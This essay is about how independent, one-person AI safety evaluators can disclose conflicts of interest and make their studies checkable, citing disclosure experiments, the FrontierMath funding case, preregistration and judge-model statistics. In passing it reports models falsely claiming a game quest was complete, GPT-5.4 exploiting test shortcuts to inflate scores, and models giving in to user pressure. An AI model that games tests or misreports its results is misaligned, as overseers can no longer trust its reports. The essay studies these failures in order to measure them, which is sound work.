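A reader learns little from a bare disclaimer, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 solo authors have a conflict of interest. Of the authors without a conflict, 90% write that they are not affiliated with the developer. 70% of the conflicted authors write the same, and it is true, because their ties are credits, shares or past jobs. About 16% of the authors who include the disclaimer then have a conflict, compared with 20% of all the authors.

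Now suppose authors are asked instead for an itemised denial, which names each kind of tie and rules it out. Again, 90% of unconflicted authors write one, but only 10% of conflicted authors do, because they would have to lie.

| What the author does | Authors without a conflict | Authors with a conflict | Chance that the author has no conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "not affiliated" | 720 | 140 | 84% |
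| Omits it | 80 | 60 | 57% |
| Writes an itemised denial | 720 | 20 | 97% |
| Omits it | 80 | 180 | 31% |

Before reading anything, the reader should be 80% confident that an author has no conflict. The bare disclaimer raises this only to about 84%, because unconflicted authors write it just 1.3 times as often as conflicted ones. The itemised denial raises it to about 97%, because unconflicted authors write it nine times as often.

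Itemised denials also make omissions more informative. An author who omits the bare disclaimer may have forgotten it, but one who omits an itemised denial that nearly everyone else provides more likely than not has a conflict to declare. This inference depends on the custom being common. If only half of the authors without conflicts wrote the longer statement, readers could still be about 95% confident that an author who wrote it had no conflict, but their confidence in an author who didn't would fall only to 69%.

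Nobody knows the real percentages, and the 10% is the least certain because it has to cover both authors who lie and those whose tie isn't on the list. Epstein could deny every item on his list, but he also declares two interests that it missed, neither involving the developers. He runs a consultancy that could sell advice on clinical AI, and publicity for the study might bring it customers. He had also planned to continue the project if the leading model measurably failed, and after seeing some results he raised the pass mark from 90% to 95%, which made failure easier to find.

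Because Epstein reports the change, readers can check whether it mattered. The leading model scored 92.7%, with a margin of error from 87.1% to 96.0%. Both pass marks fall inside that range, so the verdict was "undecided" under either one.

### Pseudonyms, day jobs and fellowships

*Claude Self Study* appears under its author's online handle. A pseudonymous author can deny a developer's endorsement as effectively as a named one, since readers don't need a name to understand that Anthropic isn't behind the project. An itemised denial is less credible from such an author, because nobody can look up their employment history and they would risk little by lying. If half of the conflicted authors in the example were willing to lie under a pseudonym, an itemised denial would raise the reader's confidence to only 88%. The denial is more credible under a pseudonym used for years, since its owner has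 a reputation to protect.

An author with an ordinary technology job may consider it unrelated to the study, but readers need the employer's name to judge that for themselves. Marks names NatWest, which readers can recognize as a bank. *False Fixed Points* doesn't name the employer, so readers can't tell whether it builds AI models, competes with a company that does, or has no interest in the matter. Even a name may not be enough. An engineer who works on Amazon's warehouse software might honestly call the job unrelated to Claude, yet Amazon also sells access to Claude. (Some of Epstein's calls to Claude Fable 5 went through Amazon's service.) If the engineer is paid partly in Amazon shares, she also has a small financial interest.

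The word "affiliated" is hardest to apply to fellowships. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has its own fellows programme, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide many of the mentors for MATS, an independent research programme. A fellow who receives a stipend from Anthropic and tests Claude with an Anthropic mentor can't truthfully use the disclaimer, even if she isn't an employee, because she is doing the work with the developer. If she tests an OpenAI model instead, she can truthfully write that she is not affiliated with OpenAI, but readers won't learn that one of its main competitors pays her. A MATS fellow with an Anthropic mentor could defend the disclaimer on the grounds that MATS is a separate organisation, but her mentor may have helped choose the question and may later help her find a job. In each case, readers would learn more from the names of the programme,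 its funder and the mentor's employer than from any form of "not affiliated".

### A fuller statement

A better statement needn't be long. This one is invented, for an engineer who has tested a Claude model in her spare time:

> I designed, ran and wrote up this study alone. Anthropic did not commission or endorse it, and nobody there saw it before publication. I paid $410 for API access and used $300 in free credits from Anthropic. I work for Harrow Lane Software, which sells payroll systems and uses OpenAI's models in one of them. Harrow Lane had no part in this study. I have never worked for an AI developer, but I applied to Anthropic in March 2026 and may apply again. I own no shares in any AI developer or its major investors, except through a pension fund. No agreement limits what I can publish about Claude. I sell no safety products, but I write a paid newsletter about AI failures,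 and this study will appear in it.

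## What disclosing a conflict of interest does to authors and readers

The engineer in that invented statement discloses free credits, a job application and a newsletter. Readers now know more about her, but it's less clear how they should use the information, because they can't tell whether the newsletter affected her results, or by how much. Experiments suggest that people handle such disclosures rather badly.

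### Conflict, bias and misconduct

A conflict of interest is a situation that could distort a person's judgement, bias is the distortion itself, and misconduct is deliberate wrongdoing. Epstein, the general practitioner, had a conflict because of his consultancy. He may have been biased when he raised the pass mark partway through his study, or he may just have preferred a stricter standard. Hiding the change would have been close to misconduct, but he reported it.

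Cain writes in his doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, that most people imagine a conflicted expert as someone who consciously lies for gain, whereas research suggests that the bias is more often unintentional. An evaluator can sincerely believe she is being fair and still read an ambiguous transcript in the way that suits her. Readers who are sure of her honesty may then see no reason to discount what she says. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that, among laboratory experiments, disclosure works best in those that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

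Disclosing a conflict also leaves it in place. To remove it, an evaluator must cut the tie, for instance by selling her shares or paying for her own API calls. To manage it, she keeps the tie but limits its effect on the result, perhaps by asking someone with no stake to grade the answers. Large organisations combine several of these measures. The research organisation RAND says at the front of its reports, including *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), that it uses staff training, project screening and mandatory disclosure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work under standard terms of engagement as well as disclose conflicts, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

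Disclosure is the cheapest of these measures, and Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that it is part of virtually every policy on conflicts of interest. Disclosure could lead readers to discount the results, encourage authors to avoid ties they would have to declare, and show critics where to look for problems.

### What readers do with a warning

Discounting a result for a disclosed conflict of interest is hard. The reader has to estimate how much the conflict affected the result and correct by that amount, and this works only if the disclosure doesn't also make the advice worse.

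Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, an article with the same title as the dissertation. They divided 147 students into advisers and estimators. Advisers examined each of six jars closely. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed what the coins were worth. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, the advisers did too. In the other two groups, the advisers earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the researchers told the estimators so in only one of those groups, in large bold type under the suggestion.

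| What advisers earned money for | Average suggestion | Amount above the adviser's own private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate guesses, disclosed | $16.48 | Within $1 |
| High guesses, not disclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| High guesses, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

The jars held $18.16 on average, so disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations. Advisers who expect the reader to discount their advice may inflate it to compensate, and advisers who know the reader has been warned may feel less guilty about misleading them. The estimators generally discounted the advice less than they should have.

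*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found the same result with 97 pairs of people and a grid of dots. In each pair, an adviser who knew how many dots were filled in advised an estimator who saw only a small corner of the grid. Advisers overstated the number by 92 dots on average when the conflict was disclosed, compared with 29 when it wasn't. Estimators who knew about the conflict said they trusted the advice less, yet they overestimated by 100 dots, compared with 14 for those who didn't know.

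One problem with disclosure is that a number can keep influencing readers even after they are warned about its source. Cain describes an experiment in which he and Moore asked 112 students factual questions, such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50% too high or 50% too low. Some students also read that the figure came from a person trying to push their answer up, or down. The warnings made no significant difference, and the answers still followed the figure. A reader who sees a headline that a chatbot fails 40% of the time will probably remember the 40% better than the note that the author sells chatbot filters.

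Doctors seem to discount research that discloses industry funding, at least in some experiments. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, showed 269 specialists in internal medicine the abstracts of trials of three invented drugs. They varied how rigorous each trial was and what the abstract disclosed about its funding. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the physicians had more confidence in the more rigorous trials. But they had less confidence in trials funded by drug companies and were less willing to prescribe the drugs, even when the trials were large and well designed. They had the most confidence in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

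Kesselheim and colleagues found this worrying. The Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard, quotes their view that a trial's rigour, "not its funding disclosure", should mainly determine its credibility. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defended the physicians. Their caution seems reasonable to the extent that they had only an abstract. An abstract leaves out most of what happened in a trial, and internal documents uncovered through lawsuits show that companies reported favourable results selectively. A reader who can examine a trial's full data has much less reason to judge it by its funding.

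It is also unclear whether doctors discount like this outside an experiment. The physicians in Kesselheim's study knew the trials were invented and that the researchers were studying reactions to funding, so some may have given the answer they thought they should. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a randomised trial with general practitioners, found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts greatly affected their confidence in a study's conclusions.

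*Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* that covered 838 reviewers and 1,480 manuscripts over nearly four years. Software chose which reviewers would receive the authors' full conflict-of-interest statements, so that most papers had both a reviewer who received them and one who did not. Reviewers who received the statements gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, and the others gave 2.70. For papers whose authors had declared a conflict, the averages were 2.96 and 2.85, so reviewers who were told of the conflict were, if anything, slightly more generous.

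The information in the email had no measurable effect on the reviewers' evaluations, even though 78% of those who received it remembered seeing it. The reviewers also tended to agree that they knew how it should affect their evaluation.

The journal's form counted government and university grants as conflicts, which weakens the result, because a reviewer could sensibly ignore a declaration of that kind. Only 115 of the 525 papers with a declared conflict involved company money. But the scores for those 115 papers barely differed either (2.88 with the statement and 2.85 without), and the margin of error rules out a drop of more than about a quarter of a point. The journal's editors had said it would take a difference of 0.4 points to change their minds about a paper.

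Readers, then, may ignore a disclosure or mark the study down by a fixed amount with little regard for its quality, and neither response serves the disclosure's purpose. John and colleagues point out that the reviewers had not been told how to use the information, and a solo evaluator's readers usually get no guidance either. An evaluator could help by explaining how each tie might have affected the work and which results it could not have affected.

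### What authors and critics do

Sah and Loewenstein repeated their dot experiment with 101 new advisers who, unlike those in the coin-jar experiment, could avoid the conflict of interest. These advisers chose between a payment for accurate guesses and a larger one for guesses that were far too high. When their choice stayed secret, 63% took the larger, conflicted payment, compared with 33% when they had to disclose it. As a result, 35% of the people they advised guessed correctly under disclosure, compared with 14% under secrecy.

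A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, added a group who could decide whether to disclose. In that group 24% took the conflicted payment, compared with 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 39% when there was no disclosure. Voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as compulsory disclosure, but the experimenters told people when their adviser had chosen not to disclose, which rarely happens with a blog post. Outside the laboratory, people often fail to notice an omission. Sah and Loewenstein cite research showing that films released without first being shown to critics earned more than films with bad reviews.

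This suggests that disclosure by a solo evaluator does the most good when she can still refuse the tie, as with free credits or a consulting job. Declaring a past job at OpenAI doesn't undo it. With a tie like that, the coin-jar result should concern her as much as her readers, because she may feel freer to press her case once she has admitted the tie.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether disclosure helps critics, but an example from medicine shows how it might. The news organisation ProPublica built a database of payments from seven drug companies to American doctors. *Characteristics of physicians receiving large payments from pharmaceutical companies* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2012) compared those payments with what the recipients had disclosed in their publications. Such a check requires a record of the payment separate from the recipient's disclosure, but when a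 developer gives someone free API credits, usually only the two of them have a record of it.

None of these experiments involved AI evaluation, and some of the findings probably apply to it better than others. The advisers in the laboratory were anonymous, offered a single number without supporting evidence, and gained only if the other person got the answer wrong. An evaluator who signs her work and publishes her transcripts has more to lose by exaggerating. But reputation may not fully solve the problem. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They still warn that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, though they add that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

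Sah and Loewenstein also mention that people sometimes feel pressure to follow advice they distrust, because refusing would insult the adviser. That could easily happen in a doctor's surgery but is hard to imagine with a blog post. The findings on readers seem more applicable to independent safety evaluations. A specialist who reads a whole solo study closely is in much the same position as John's reviewers, while a journalist who reads only the summary is closer to Kesselheim's physicians.

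In medicine, readers can also usually guess the direction of the bias, because drug companies want their drugs to look good. An individual evaluator's ties can bias results either way, so readers need to know what the ties are before they can guess the direction.

### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built to test frontier models. It measures capability rather than safety, and it was not a solo study, since more than 60 mathematicians worked on it. The case is still useful because Epoch AI eventually explained publicly what it had withheld and why.

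Epoch AI announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. (The investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot.) On 20 December, OpenAI unveiled its o3 model and advertised a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, against a previous best of 2.0%. The same day, Epoch AI published the fifth version of its paper, the first to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

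That line left out the most important facts, which are in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the benchmark but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

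Many of the mathematicians knew none of this. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems or work on them in shared online editors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most believed only Epoch AI would use their work. Epoch AI had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but had not named the company.

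In January 2025, one of Epoch AI's contractors published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, then apologized. He said that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the funding until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI was slightly more critical of itself in a later account. It said that it had needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, and had asked for it before the November announcement, but that nothing in the agreement had stopped it from telling every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor.

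OpenAI clearly had a conflict of interest, since it was advertising its score on a test whose answers it owned, but that doesn't show the score was inflated. Nobody in the LessWrong discussion showed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, and Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement that it wouldn't. Several commenters replied that a company could still benefit by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested o3 on the holdout set, which it was still developing.

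Disclosure helped critics see what to ask about. Within days they were asking how large the holdout set was and whether OpenAI had the written solutions or just the final answers. But disclosure couldn't show whether the score was sound. Testing that required a way of managing the conflict, in this case the holdout set.

Epoch AI kept its tie to OpenAI, which commissioned a further set of even harder problems, but it changed its disclosure practices. It promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish both. Its *Support Us* page now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, with dates and amounts, though the list may not include payments for commissioned work. OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath has also become easier for readers to find. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, says in its data description that OpenAI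 funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested.

### What a solo evaluator should disclose

FrontierMath's readers needed to know more than that OpenAI had funded it, because OpenAI's access to the benchmark mattered more than the money. The items below therefore cover what each party received as well as what it gave.

- Funding: who paid, roughly how much, and what they received in return, such as early results or ownership of the test questions. An evaluator who paid for everything herself should say so, because otherwise readers have to guess.
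- Credits: their value, who gave them, and whether the giver can withdraw them. People rarely think of credits as funding, and outsiders have no other way to find out about them.
- Equity: shares or options in the developer, its rivals and their main investors. Shares in the developer and shares in a rival pull in opposite directions, so "I own some AI stocks" isn't enough.
- Past and prospective employment: jobs with any AI developer, with dates, and any applications or talks under way. The form that John's authors filled in asked about the previous 36 months, which is a sensible minimum. A past job may also be the best evidence of the author's expertise, so this item can work in her favour.
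- Agreements: any contract or access terms that limit what she can publish, including limits on mentioning the agreement itself. If she can't name the other party, she can at least say that there is something she can't discuss. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested putting such questions to Epoch AI and letting it answer yes, no or "can't reply".
- Pre-publication review: who saw a draft, what power they had over it, and what changed. A developer's comments may correct a mistake or soften a finding, and the final text looks the same either way.
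- Products sold: software, consulting, courses or paid writing that would do better if the model did badly, or well. Readers who are looking only for ties to the developer will miss these.
- Public positions: earlier predictions about the model, campaigns for or against its maker, or bets on the outcome. Someone who has spent a year calling a model dangerous will find it awkward to report that it passed. The form in John's trial asked about money and material support, so an author could complete it honestly without mentioning any of this.

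### Whether candour costs too much

An evaluator who answers all eight items may look worse than one who writes only "not affiliated", because she has given critics more to object to. The physicians in Kesselheim's study rated good trials lower because of a single line about funding. Authors will learn to disclose less if readers penalize them for disclosing fully.

Sah and Loewenstein's third experiment gives some support to this objection and also suggests an answer. They asked people to rate their trust in the advice from 1 to 5. They don't report a separate average for conflicted advisers who chose to disclose, but it works out at about 3.0.

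| Adviser | Average trust in the advice |
|---|---|
| No conflict, and chose to say so | 3.91 |
| Conflict, in the group with no disclosure | 3.34 |
| Conflict, and chose to disclose it | About 3.0 |
| Conflict, and the reader knew that the adviser had declined to disclose | 2.56 |

The last two rows rest on 11 and 9 advisers, so the exact numbers mean little, but the order makes sense. Conflicted advisers who disclosed their conflict were trusted somewhat less than those whose silence went unnoticed, and somewhat more than those whose silence was noticed. The penalty for disclosing may be smaller among expert readers, since John's reviewers didn't mark down conflicted papers at all.

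The objection is therefore right for now, while most readers don't notice what a solo evaluator has left out. The remedy is for every evaluator to answer the same eight items, writing "none" where it applies. Omissions would then stand out, and a candid statement wouldn't be longer than anyone else's. No one can impose this on people who publish on their own blogs, but forums, journals and newsletters could ask for it before they publish a study. Until they do, a candid evaluator can at least keep her list short and start with the tie most likely to have affected her results.

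## What makes a one-person study believable on its own evidence

A full disclosure tells readers which way an evaluator might lean, but not whether the result is right. To judge that without trusting the author, they have to check the study itself, and one person can supply nearly everything this requires. Readers need to know what claim the author set out to test, whether the test measures it, and which model and harness produced the answers. They also need transcripts, code and some evidence that the grading was accurate.

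### Committing to a claim in advance

An evaluator who tries twenty scenarios and reports only the three most alarming can mislead readers even if every sentence in the paper is true. Preregistration guards against this. Before collecting data, the researcher uploads the hypotheses, methods and analysis plan to a repository that records the date, such as the Open Science Framework. The plan can stay private until the study is published, when readers can compare the two. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) builds a protocol for AI evaluations around this step. Researchers may still change the plan or explore the data, provided they say so.

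*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) shows how a single author can test their own findings with a replication. Parikh, who works at Cornell Tech, sent 60 models a set of conversations in which a user pushes for something over four turns, for instance by insisting that 5 × 9 is 54 or begging for a false doctor's note. Parikh developed the scoring rules on three of these scenes, froze the rules, and then preregistered six new scenes as a replication. More capable models gave in less often in both sets, with correlations of -0.64 and -0.69. Differences between developers in how often their models gave in weren't statistically significant in the first set but were clear in the second, although most of the difference came from a single turn of one scene.

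Timing is the weak point of preregistration for solo work. A small study through an API may take an afternoon, so an author could run it, look at the results and only then register the "plan". In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) made the order harder to fake by saving the rules for one series of tests in a code repository 18 seconds before the run began. The run's log records which version of the code it used, so Bronder would have had to fabricate hours of logs to reverse the order. Bronder also admits to drafting the rules for an earlier series while it was running, though before reading any results.

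*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) offers a neater solution to p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a striking result. The researcher registers the prompts, settings and exclusion rules, then runs the decisive test on the next model released that meets criteria fixed in advance. Nobody can see the model's answers beforehand because it isn't out yet. This works well for claims about chatbots in general, but it can't settle a claim about the model on sale today.

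Preregistration still seems to be very rare in AI evaluation. According to a funding application, *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a project called Evaluation Cards found preregistration in 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. This figure is second-hand, and the applicant has an interest in it being low because the application seeks money for a preregistration tool.

### Whether the test measures the claim

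A preregistered test can still measure the wrong thing. In July 2026, ten government members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science agreed on the network's *Best Practice*, which asks evaluators to define in advance exactly what they are measuring and what they are leaving out.

For each scene, Parikh wrote down the position that the model should keep. Some of these positions are debatable. In one scene, a student wants to leave nursing school in her last semester to run an online shop. Most current models warn her twice and then apologise for doing so, which Parikh counts as giving in. Parikh concedes that many readers will find the apology reasonable. Those readers can rescore the results their own way because the rule and the transcripts are public.

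Bronder's experiments show how much a small design choice can change a result. The model GLM-5.2 played a text adventure and had to report how its quest had ended, while the game software tracked the actual outcome. When the model could answer only "complete" or "unreachable", it chose one of the two in 38 of 40 games. It answered "complete" in 22 of them, and all 22 answers were wrong. After Bronder allowed a third answer, "incomplete", and adjusted the instructions to match, the model gave one of the first two answers in only 7 of 40 games. In a separate comparison, adding one sentence about what counted as winning cut false verdicts from 18 of 59 games to none of 58.

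Someone who ran only the original version could have accurately reported that the model falsely claims success in more than half of its games, but would have missed that much of this behaviour came from the forced choice. Bronder tested one model in one invented world, and the 40 games were ten runs on each of four maps, so the effects may be smaller with other models or in other settings.

Safety tests are particularly likely to lead the model, because the evaluator has to create an opportunity for bad behaviour and can easily overdo it. The notice about press contacts in Anthropic's drought simulation was a mild case of this. Evaluators can control for it by running the same scenario without the suspicious detail, or the same prompt on other models.

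Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains why controls matter. The strength of a test depends on how often it draws a harmful reply from an unsafe model and how often it draws one from a safe model. If the figures are 90% and 10%, a single harmful reply multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, and a single clean reply divides them by nine. Kaur calculates that matching the evidence from that one clean reply would take about 4,400 clean prompts on a benchmark where the unsafe model fails once in 1,000 prompts and the safe model half as often. But if the test draws a harmful reply from both kinds of model 90% of the time, the reply is worthless as evidence, however shocking the transcript. The other companies' models in SnitchBench served as a control of this kind.

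### A record that others can check

To repeat a study, other researchers need more detail than "I tested Claude." Under the network's guidance, evaluators should report the model version, the company that served it, the version of their code and all relevant settings. The company matters because two companies can run the same model with different memory limits or different numerical shortcuts, and get different behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) lists every model by the exact name used to call it, with its reasoning settings and the dates of the queries. Its numbers are meant to be checked against its stored measurements rather than a fresh run, since the companies may change the models at any time. This precaution seems sensible given the reversal that Kirgis and colleagues saw within two months at a single API endpoint.

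The harness needs the same care. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends choosing it to fit the claim the evaluator wants to support. To show that one model outperforms another, the evaluator should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. To show the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the best harness and the largest budget that a capable user plausibly would. To test safeguards, the evaluator should attack them as hard as the relevant attacker would.

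Money matters most for elicitation. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test in which the AISI raised a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Performance rose by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Most individuals would struggle to pay for repeated runs of that size. A solo evaluator can still report what the model managed within a stated budget, as long as they call the result a lower bound on its ability. Elicitation matters less for a claim about ordinary behaviour, such as whether a chatbot flatters a deluded user, because ordinary users don't build elaborate software around the model.

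Evaluators who adjust their prompts to get better results should set aside some test items for the final measurement. Otherwise the prompts may fit the quirks of the items and inflate the score. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and the rest for the reported score.

Summary scores can hide serious errors that are obvious in the transcripts. In one of Bronder's games, the model wrote, "But I do not halt yet", but the software recorded a halt and marked the quest complete. METR found a more consequential example in GPT-5.4. The model's raw results suggested that it could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers removed the successes it had gained by exploiting shortcuts in the tests.

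Publishing the transcripts lets readers look for such errors themselves. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) includes the raw replies and the grade given to each one, so a reader who disagrees with a grade can change it and recalculate the result. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) includes its preregistrations and hashes of its other files, but readers can't check the results until the code and run logs are released. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. If the code is released later, readers can use the hash to confirm that nobody has edited it since the hash was computed.

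Some transcripts shouldn't be public, such as those containing a working recipe for a weapon. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian safety institute's advice to be as open as possible about purpose and method while withholding sensitive test data and jailbreak details. A solo evaluator could publish the harmless transcripts and show the rest privately to a qualified reader.

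### How much 300 trials can show

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 300 different requests for help with a scam, and it helps with 3 of them. The failure rate in the test is 1%, but the true rate for requests of this kind could be lower or higher. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the plausible range, and it copes well with small counts:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

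Here p is the observed rate (0.01), n is the number of trials (300), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The range runs from about 0.3% to 2.9%, so the evaluator can't tell whether the model helps one scammer in 300 or one in 35.

If the model refuses all 300 requests, its true failure rate may still be above zero. The rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3 divided by the number of trials, which is 1% here, because a model with a true failure rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure (0.99^300).

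Both calculations assume that the trials are independent. Many evaluators instead write 30 prompts and run each of them 10 times, which also produces 300 replies. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains the problem with counting these separately. Replies to the same prompt share its topic, its difficulty and whatever pull it has on the model, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between replies to the same prompt is 0.5, each prompt's replies carry less information by a factor of

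1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5

The 300 replies then give only about as much information as 55 independent ones. With 3 failures, the plausible range for the failure rate widens to roughly 0.1% to 8%. With no failures, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 5%.

Repeating the same prompts more times barely helps. If the evaluator runs each of the 30 prompts 100 times, the 3,000 replies provide only about as much information as 59 independent ones. Writing more prompts is far better, and it takes more time but doesn't add to the API cost. A few repetitions are still useful for showing how much the model varies. When Bronder repeated one fixed set-up ten times on each of four maps, the verdicts varied on three of them, so a single run could easily have been misleading.

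None of this requires a statistician. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that calculates ranges by prompt rather than by reply and estimates in advance how many prompts a study needs. No formula can fix a poor choice of prompts, though. Parikh kept only scenes on which a trial group of models disagreed. That is a good way to compare models, but it means the overall rate of giving in, 34% on the new scenes, doesn't describe everyday use.

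### When a model does the grading

So far the example has assumed that somebody correctly identified the three failures. Usually a judge model does this, and judge models make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful replies that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity sounds reliable. If 1% of 10,000 replies are harmful, it produces these results:

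| Replies | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

About 85% of the flags are false (495 of 585), and the judge reports a failure rate of 5.85% when the true rate is 1%. Harmless replies are so common that even a small error rate among them produces more false flags than there are real failures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the direction of the error depends on the true rate. By the paper's formula, this judge's reported rate is too high when the true rate is below a third and too low when it is above. Raw scores from judge models are therefore most misleading for rare failures, which are often the ones that safety researchers care about.

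The Rogan-Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised in 1978 for imperfect medical tests, recovers the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0085 ÷ 0.85, which is 1%. If the judge flags fewer replies than its false alarms alone would produce, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier with a specificity of 96.8% and sets negative results to zero.

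To use the formula, the evaluator has to know how accurate the judge is, which requires people to grade a sample of the same replies. For rare failures, the sample has to be very large. If the judge's real specificity were 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%, and at 94% it would be zero. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point would take roughly 1,800 replies that people had graded as harmless. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a judge may be more accurate on one model's replies than on another's, so correcting both with the same figures can create a false difference between the models.

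A solo evaluator with 300 replies can more simply check the judge's flags by hand. The judge would flag about 18 replies, and a person can read those in about an hour and discard the false alarms. The evaluator can also read a random sample of the replies the judge passed to estimate roughly how many harmful ones it missed, though a small sample will probably contain none of them.

Asking the same model to judge a reply several times is a poor substitute for human checks, because a model that misjudges a reply once tends to misjudge it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that on one benchmark, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

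Human graders aren't a perfect standard either. Three people labelled how each model held out or gave in on 50 of Parikh's transcripts, and they agreed with one another less than the six judge models did (0.46 against 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement). But higher agreement doesn't show that the judge models are more accurate, since they may all make the same mistake.

The developer's own model is an awkward choice of judge. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google grade their own and one another's replies in 3,000 mental-health, companion and coaching messages. On a 0-to-5 scale, Google's Gemini gave its own family's replies nearly a point more than the other two judges did. GPT-5 and Claude each gave their own families' replies about 0.12 points less than the other judges did, which Keeman and Keeman describe as mild self-criticism.

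On average, Gemini was lenient with every model, which accounts for a good part of its extra point. Claude was normally about 0.6 points harsher than the average of the other two judges but only 0.12 points harsher on its own replies, which looks like bias towards itself. Gemini's leniency was a problem whatever its cause, because Gemini flagged poor handling of a crisis in only 9.7% of the relevant turns, while Claude flagged it in 30.8%. Averaging the three judges' scores, a common remedy, leaves some of that leniency in the final score.

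Keeman and Keeman disclose that they paid for the study themselves. They built the judge model they recommend, and their only human reference was one psychologist from their own lab, so readers should treat their ranking of the judges with some caution. Their more basic finding, that the choice of judge can change the number of reported failures severalfold, is easier to accept because it only requires comparing the judges with one another.

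Parikh's study used two judge models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Parikh recalculated the results three times, leaving out one company's judges each time, and the differences between developers remained. A solo evaluator can add this safeguard for the price of some extra API calls. At a minimum, the judges should not all come from the company under test, as happened when Spiral-Bench used GPT-5 to grade GPT-5.

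### Why one failure can prove more than a clean result

Suppose the evaluator in the scam example wants to know whether the model will *ever* help a scammer. One genuine transcript in which it helps is enough to show that it will. Refusals of all 300 requests are only weak evidence that it never will, because a model that helps with one request in 1,000 has a 74% chance of refusing all 300, and a model that helps with one in 10,000 has a 97% chance.

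Kaur makes the same point using the false-positive rate. If a model incapable of a failure would mistakenly be reported as showing it only 5% of the time, finding and reproducing that failure multiplies by 20 the odds that the model is capable of it. A benchmark that finds no failures barely changes those odds, however large it is.

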